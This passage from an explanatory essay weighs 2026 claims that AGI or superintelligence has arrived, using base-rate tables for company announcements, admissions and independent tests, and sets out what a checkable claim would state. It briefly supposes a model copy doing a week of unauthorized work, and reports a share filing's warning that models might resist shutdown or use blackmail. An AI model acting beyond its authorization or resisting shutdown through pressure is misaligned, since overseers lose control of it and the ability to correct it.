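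Other people soon made much bigger claims. On 22 November Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not identify a model or offer specific evidence. Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old. This is a good reply to the claim that machines now surpass people at everything, but it doesn't weaken the proof.

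Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi that at the start of the year AI was mostly less intelligent than the best scientists, and that it was now mostly more intelligent. Dir.bg points out that he gave no evidence. The Riemann proof makes such claims more plausible than they were in January. But as with AlphaProof, success in mathematics is weak evidence about sciences such as biology, where software can't check the answer.

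### How much a claim or an admission should count

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new model can work for a week without supervision, and the company then announces that it can. Suppose also that 90% of companies whose models have this ability would announce it, and that 45% of companies whose models lack it would make the same announcement, perhaps because they tested the model on easy work or needed to raise money.

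Now suppose the company instead delays the model's release and admits that a copy left running by mistake spent a week successfully doing unauthorized work. This admission costs it sales. Suppose 40% of companies with such a model would have something like this to admit and would admit it, compared with 4% of companies without one, which might make the admission because they misunderstood what happened.

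The table applies these figures to 1,000 companies, of which 100 have a model with the ability. The last row is for an independent test that 90% of capable models pass and 5% of the others pass by luck.

| Evidence | Companies with the ability | Companies without it | Chance that the ability is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company claims it | 90 of 100 | 405 of 900 | 18% |
| The company makes the admission | 40 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 53% |
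| The model passes the test | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% |

The announcement raises the outsider's belief only from 10% to 18%, because companies without the ability make the announcement half as often as companies that have it. The admission is much rarer, but companies with the ability are ten times as likely to make it as companies without. The real percentages are unknown, and people who disagree about a company's honesty are in effect disagreeing about the 45%, the chance that a company without the ability makes the announcement anyway.

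Silence can be more informative than a claim. Only 10 of the 100 capable companies would say nothing, compared with 495 of the other 900, so if a company stays quiet, the chance that it has the ability falls to 2%. A claim repeated by someone else may add no evidence. If a chip supplier would praise its customer's model whatever the model could do, the supplier's agreement should leave the outsider's belief at 18%. Huang's post about Astra is close to this case.

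It can be hard to judge whether a statement is against a company's interest. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its share registration to risks. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to avoid it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate them and make them safe.

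Companies selling shares in the United States have to disclose their risks, so these admissions are probably less damaging to Anthropic than they look. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. The warnings also suit Anthropic's message, since its founders told investors that they had started the company largely to help avoid AI's dangers. Anthropic did go further than it apparently had to, since SpaceX, a competitor, used only 38 of more than 250 pages for its risks. But most of Anthropic's warnings concern what might happen in the future, and a cautious lawyer would include them whether or not current models could do any of it.

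Specific admissions about present weaknesses deserve more weight because they come from people with good reasons to leave them out. Brockman acknowledged in April that AI still struggled with some very basic tasks that people can do. OpenAI published Astra's weak results on office tasks as well as its near-perfect scores on other tests. Huang put the odds of AI agents building Nvidia at 0%, although that remark also flatters Nvidia. These statements count against the claim that AGI has arrived.

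### What a checkable claim would state

A company that wanted outsiders to believe it had built AGI could make its claim much easier to check. Before the test, it would publish a definition of AGI that its system could fail to meet. It would identify the exact model version, harness and tools, and say whether customers could use the same combination. It would report who chose the tasks, how many attempts the system had, how much people helped, what it cost, and how people did on the same tasks. An outside group would run the test or check the results, and would have the right to publish a failure.

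The claims made in 2026 differ widely on these points.

| Claim | Definition | System | Conditions | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman: AGI is here | None given | Probably Astra | None given | None |
| Musk: superintelligence is here | None given | None named | None given | None |
| Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Actions compared with a human median | Astra with a named harness | Published | ARC Prize ran the test |
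| The Riemann proof is correct | The hypothesis as stated in Mathlib | Irrelevant to the claim | Code published | Lean and Mathlib groups |
| Claude did the crucial work on the proof | None given | An internal version of Claude | Alpöge's own account | None |

Someone also has to check companies' claims. Dir.bg reports that when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, prominent mathematicians complained that it was using their profession as a free verification team. The proofs appeared technically sound but were often very hard to follow, and analysing them in detail might take years. A company could pay for the checking itself, if it gave up control over who did the work and what they published.

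A good claim about bookkeeping might go like this. A named version of a model, with a named harness and no human help, kept the accounts of 200 small firms for a year. An outside auditor chose the firms at random after the company had fixed the model and the standard for success. Fifty qualified bookkeepers did the same work for comparable firms, and the model made fewer serious errors than the median bookkeeper. The auditor published every result, including those for firms that dropped out.

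A test like that would catch a system that forgot in June what its owner had told it in January, but passing it would show only that the system could do bookkeeping. To support a claim of AGI under OpenAI's charter, the company would have to repeat the test for a broad sample of occupations that someone outside the company had chosen.
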